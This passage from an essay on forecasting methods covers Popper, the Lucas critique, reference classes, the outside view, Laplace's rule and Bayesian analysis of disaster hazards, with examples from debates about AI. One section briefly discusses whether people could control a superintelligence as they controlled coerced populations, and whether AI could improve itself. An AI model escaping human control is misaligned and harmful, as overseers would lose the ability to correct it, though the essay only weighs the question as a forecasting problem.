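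Popper also offered a proof that nobody can predict the course of history, quoted in the blog post *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and we cannot scientifically predict what we will know in the future, because then we would know it already. So we cannot predict history either, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Popper did allow for conditional predictions, such as what will happen to prices if a government prints money.

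Popper's argument works best against forecasts that depend on the content of a discovery. Nobody in 1900 could have described a transistor without having largely invented it. But a forecaster can predict how fast a technology will improve without knowing how engineers will do it. Gordon Moore did this for computer chips in 1965, and trend forecasts of solar prices have done fairly well. Popper's proof doesn't rule out such forecasts, but it does show why they are never safe, because an unforeseen discovery could end the trend or speed it up.

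The post uses Popper against people who try to foresee the long-term effects of AI. One of them, Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had replied that forecasts of AI differ from forecasts of climate change only in degree. The post answers that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends. This is partly right, because we can use physics to estimate roughly how much the Earth will warm if carbon dioxide doubles. But how much carbon dioxide people will emit depends on politics, growth and future inventions, so a forecast of the actual temperature in 2100 also rests partly on trends. People who forecast AI and the economy have fewer laws to use, but they too can separate the better-known part from the rest, for example by stating how fast technology would advance if research effort kept growing at its past rate.

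### When people respond to the regularity

People can also change a pattern by acting on it. In the United States, unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%. Many economists thought governments could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting somewhat higher inflation. But in 1975 inflation was about 9% and unemployment was 8.5%.

A simple formula shows what the older data had hidden:

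inflation = expected inflation + b(u* − u)

Here u is the unemployment rate, u* is the rate at which inflation matches what people expect, and b is a constant. Suppose u* is 5%, b is 1, and people expect 1% inflation. If the government lowers unemployment to 3%, inflation rises to 3%. Once people expect 3% and ask for higher wages, the same unemployment rate brings 5% inflation, and so on. The original trade-off looked stable only because expectations had hardly moved.

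In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas turned this into a general objection, the **Lucas critique**. A statistical relationship reflects how people behave under existing policies, and they may behave differently when the policies change. A model that fits past data well can therefore fail when a government uses it to choose a new policy. Lucas recommended building models from things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

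Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted in the late 1960s that the trade-off would break down, before the data clearly showed it. Their causal argument was a better guide than the statistical record. But the critique gives no estimate of how much behaviour will change, and sometimes it changes little. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons surveyed the many articles that cited Lucas and found almost no evidence that the effect had been important in practice. The critique is a reason to ask who, if anyone, would respond to a regularity, and how.

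### The reference class problem

A base rate depends on the reference class, and any case belongs to many classes. In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn considered the chance that a 50-year-old man with tuberculosis would live to 61. An estimate from life tables for Englishmen differs from one based on records of tuberculosis patients. Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But a case may belong to several narrow classes that don't contain one another, such as Englishmen with tuberculosis and tuberculosis patients who live in Madeira.

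The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the difficulty affects nearly every theory of probability, not just those that define probability as a frequency. His solution was to treat probabilities as conditional from the start. The man has one chance of survival given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and these don't conflict. But he still has to decide which figure to use when he buys an annuity.

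The problem is worse for unique events. The earlier estimates of the chance of another break in world growth by 2100 were about 1% when counting in years and nearly 30% when counting in doublings of the economy. It would take centuries to collect enough data of the same kind to choose between them, so a forecaster has to argue about causes, such as whether larger economies produce more inventions.

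### The dispute over the outside view

The best evidence for starting with base rates comes from people's plans. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes a team that Kahneman had joined to write a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. When Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curricula how similar teams had done, the expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Yet his own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, and the team took eight years to finish.

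Later studies found the same mistake in ordinary tasks. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took about 56. People who plan a task tend to imagine it going well and overlook the many small things that could delay it. Records of how long similar tasks took reflect those delays, even when nobody can list them in advance.

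These tests involved tasks that people had done many times. In a 2003 article, Lovallo and Kahneman acknowledged that the outside view may fail to predict extreme outcomes that have no precedent. How much that matters depends on how often such outcomes occur.

In 2008 Hanson used the outside view to argue on his blog that the best guide to the next great change in growth comes from earlier ones, such as those brought by farming and industry. Those changes suggest an economy that doubles within weeks or months. Others use the outside view to predict another century of growth at about 2%. Both forecasts draw on the record of past growth, so the choice of which past cases to use matters far more here than the decision to take an outside view.

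The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the outside view works when a new case resembles the old ones as much as they resemble one another, as in predicting when students will finish their essays. He thought it fails when a new cause is at work, such as an AI that could improve its own intelligence, and that we can learn little about such an AI from the history of farms and factories. He also complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end a discussion. If one side compares AI with electricity and the other with the arrival of a new intelligent species, each can cite a record, and only an argument about how AI works can decide between them.

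Yudkowsky is right that a base rate from cases with different causes may be worthless. But causal arguments have a track record too, and it is not always good. One argument held that recent AI systems were about as intelligent as insects and ran on computers about as powerful as an insect's nervous system, so human-level AI should arrive once computers match the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already compared the best machines of his day with insects in *Mind Children* (1988), and Nick Bostrom later dated the insect stage to the 1970s, though perhaps only in passing. Computing power has grown many thousandfold since then, so these comparisons can't all have been accurate. This doesn't refute the conclusion about human-level AI, but it suggests that people are too quick to equate current machines with insects.

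Kokotajlo argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the term "outside view" has come to cover too many methods, including base rates, extrapolated trends, analogies, deference to experts and the rule that weird claims are probably false. The evidence from forecasting tournaments mainly supports using base rates on questions that resolve within a few years, and it is little help in deciding whether to distrust weird ideas. He recommended that forecasters name the method they are using. This seems right, because someone can have good reason to trust a trend in chip prices but none to trust an analogy between AI and electricity.

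### Where does the burden of proof lie?

People often respond to forecasts of drastic change by saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, treats this as an appeal to a base rate. If a founder says their startup will be the next Google, a sceptic can point to the huge number of startups that were not. This gives the claim a low starting probability, and the founder has to show what makes this startup different.

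Karnofsky applied this to his own view that there was a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries and will last as long again, the chance that a randomly chosen century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. But this century is not random, since the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He thought it reasonable to start from about 1 in 1,000.

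The size of the burden then follows from **Bayes' theorem**, which states how evidence should change a probability:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

To raise a claim's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 20%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 250 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the starting probability is 1 in 10 million, the evidence must be about 2.5 million times as likely. Most of the disagreement could therefore come from the starting probability rather than the evidence about AI.

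The history of failed attempts gives another starting point. If every possible yearly chance of success is equally likely at first, a project that has failed for n years has a chance of succeeding within the next m years of

m / (n + m + 1)

This is a version of the rule Pierre-Simon Laplace used to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Researchers began trying to build AI in about 1956. In 2021, after 65 years without general AI, the rule gave a 19% chance of success by 2036. If people had been trying for 10,000 years without success, it would have given 0.15%. A 2021 report by Tom Davidson, which Karnofsky summarises, started from more cautious assumptions and estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, using almost no information about AI itself.

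The estimate again depends on whether we count years or research effort. If the next 15 years contained as much research effort as the previous 65, Laplace's rule would give a nearly 50% chance of success in that time. The 65 years of failure were therefore much weaker evidence against rapid success than they seemed.

Karnofsky also distrusts rules that dismiss any claim that sounds wild or lacks expert support. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and such a rule would lead them to conclude that they don't. The rule therefore can't settle the question by itself, but it may still be a good place to start. If one century in a thousand is the most important, people who follow the rule are right 99.9% of the time. It becomes dangerous when they follow it so strictly that no evidence could overcome it.

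### Does "AI is different" escape all evidence?

In *But AI is Different* (May 2026), AgentMa accuses the other side of the same fault, arguing that people who worry about AI can dismiss any precedent. For example, people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so one might expect them to control AI. Those who worry reply that slaves had human goals and limited power, and that a superintelligence would have neither. AgentMa objects that because the future system is unspecified, they can say it differs from past cases in whatever way their argument needs, and that enough intelligence can supposedly overcome any obstacle. Evidence from present systems can't count against such a claim, which may be why well-informed people put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%.

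AgentMa adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so predicting an unprecedented system from abstract arguments should be harder still. An account that says it is an autonomous AI agent replied to *But AI is Different* that if we know so little, we can't be confident that AI resembles past technologies either. It concluded that we should be very uncertain, and that this uncertainty is a reason for caution when the possible losses are so large.

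Another commenter, Vivek S, argued that the history of other technologies is a good guide to how fast firms will adopt AI but a poor guide to whether AI will eventually do all intellectual work, because there is a much clearer way for AI to do that than there ever was for electricity or television. Separating the two questions is more useful than deciding in general whether AI is different, since AI might spread through hospitals as slowly as earlier inventions did while changing software research in an unprecedented way.

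AgentMa's complaint is fair when people say only that a superintelligence would find a way. But they can make the claim testable by stating how AI differs and what we should see first. The essay uses one such test when it cites the absence of recursive self-improvement in current systems as evidence that fears are overstated. Within months, METR's study of Anthropic attributed a large speed-up in the company's progress mostly to its use of AI in research. Outsiders can't fully check that finding, and it is a long way from an AI that improves itself without limit. Still, this kind of evidence should make someone more confident that AI is different in this respect, just as a long period without such a speed-up should have made them less confident.

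### Fifty quiet years under two hypotheses

Bayes' theorem also shows that a record without disasters may be only weak evidence about the future. Suppose a kind of disaster has not happened in the fifty years since it became possible. Hypothesis A is that the hazard rate has always been 1% a year. Hypothesis B is that it started at 0.1% a year and doubles every decade, perhaps because more and more people can cause the disaster. B's hazard rate reaches 3.2% a year by year 50.

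The chance of a quiet period is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. For the first T years this is

H_A = 0.01T and H_B = 0.001 × (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1)

After fifty years, the cumulative hazard is 0.50 under A (H_A) and 0.447 under B (H_B). The chance of fifty years without a disaster is therefore 61% under A and 64% under B, so such a record is little help in choosing between them. But over the next twenty years, the cumulative hazard is 0.20 under A and 1.385 under B, which makes the chance of a disaster 18% under A and 75% under B.

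Someone who initially thought A and B equally likely should now give B a 51% chance. The overall chance of a disaster in the next twenty years is then

0.49 × 18% + 0.51 × 75% ≈ 47%

The answer depends mostly on how likely B seemed at the start.

| Initial probability of B | Chance of a disaster in the next 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 75% | 61% |
| 90% | 70% |

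Even when B starts with only a 10% probability, it accounts for about a third of the total risk. A forecaster who considers only the more likely hypothesis would therefore underestimate the risk considerably.

Norton makes a similar point about the series 1, 3, 5, 7. Both continuations predict those four numbers with certainty, so the evidence leaves their relative odds unchanged. He concludes that Bayesian methods are the wrong tool for that problem, because the initial probabilities alone determine the result. That seems too harsh for the forecaster's problem. The calculation doesn't settle where the initial probabilities should come from, but it shows that the dispute is about them and how much they affect the forecast. Knowledge of the cause, such as how many people can now obtain a dangerous technology, is a better basis for them than the uneventful past record.

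More quiet years would eventually count against B, though the danger rises before it falls. The next table starts from equal initial probabilities.

| Quiet years so far | Probability of B | Chance of a disaster in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 24% |
| 60 | 42% | 31% |
| 70 | 24% | 28% |
| 80 | 5% | 14% |

Between years 50 and 60, B becomes less likely, but the hazard it implies grows faster than its probability falls. So a forecaster can become more confident that the risk is constant and still be right to worry more about the coming decade.

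Near misses can help distinguish the hypotheses sooner. Suppose that under both hypotheses there are on average ten near misses for every disaster, and that four near misses have occurred in the fifty years. If all four came in the second half, that pattern is about nine times as likely under B as under A, and the chance of a disaster in the next twenty years rises from 47% to 70%. If two came in each half, the pattern is about three and a half times as likely under A as under B, and the chance falls from 47% to 31%. But people may report near misses more carefully in later years, which would make a constant risk look like a rising one.

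### Forecasting when the process may have changed

For quantities with yearly data, a common compromise is to give recent years more weight. A forecaster might multiply the weight by 0.95 for each year further back, so that it halves about every 13.5 years. The resulting average is about as precise as a plain average of 39 years. A smaller multiplier makes the forecast respond faster to change but also makes it more sensitive to chance variation.

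Whether to drop old data depends on the size of the change. Suppose an economy has sixty years of records, growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and average growth fell from 3% to 2% twenty years ago. Estimating the current average from the last twenty years gives a typical error of 0.45 points, while using all sixty years gives 0.71, because most of the data come from before the fall. If growth had fallen by only 0.25 points, the full record would give the smaller error, 0.31 against 0.45. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that including some data from before a structural break can improve forecasts, since the gain in precision may outweigh a little bias. In practice, forecasters must also estimate when the break happened and how large it was.

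The British economist David Hendry and his co-authors, including Michael Clements and Jennifer Castle, have studied why economic forecasts repeatedly err in the same direction. They mainly blame **location shifts**, which are sudden changes in the average around which a quantity varies. Many models are built on the assumption that the economy will return to its old average, so after a shift they keep forecasting a return that doesn't happen. British output per hour grew by about 2% a year before the financial crisis of 2008 and by about 0.5% a year in the decade after it. Year after year, official forecasters expected growth to return to near its old rate.

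Suppose a model assumes that half the gap between current and normal growth closes each year. If growth has fallen permanently from 2% to 0.5%, the model forecasts 1.25% every year, which is 0.75 points too high. One remedy is **intercept correction**, which adds the latest error to the next forecast. Here that lowers the forecast to 0.5%, which removes the error, although the model still doesn't explain why growth fell. Andrew Martinez, Castle and Hendry found that smoothed versions of such methods would have greatly reduced the errors in forecasts of British productivity.

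Forecasting methods that adapt quickly help only after a trend has changed. They can't predict the change, and they are less accurate when the trend is stable. For example, if yearly growth varies independently around a known average, a forecast equal to last year's growth has a typical error 41% larger than a forecast equal to the average. Last year's growth becomes the better forecast only if the average has shifted by more than a typical yearly fluctuation.

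Long-range forecasts also need wider intervals if the growth rate itself may drift. For the economy of size 100 that grows by 2% a year with lasting yearly shocks of 2%, the likely range after a century was about 486 to 1,081. If the growth rate also wanders by about 0.1 percentage points a year, that range widens to roughly 220 to 2,400. After ten years, the 95% range widens only from about 13% to 14% either way, so a ten-year test could not show that the narrower century range was badly wrong.

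Experts' uncertainty is about as large. In 2018 Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published a survey in which economists forecast growth in world income per person to 2100. The median forecast was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Over ninety years, a difference of one standard deviation changes income by a factor of about 2.7.

When the possible futures differ in kind, a single range can hide what the forecaster believes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that growth stays at 2% for a century and a 10% chance that it averages 5%. An economy that starts at 100 reaches 724 in the first case and about 13,150 in the second. The probability-weighted average is about 1,970, which is far from both. A forecast is more informative if it gives the two outcomes separately, with their probabilities and the reasons for them. Readers who disagree about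 the chance of a break can then substitute their own probabilities.
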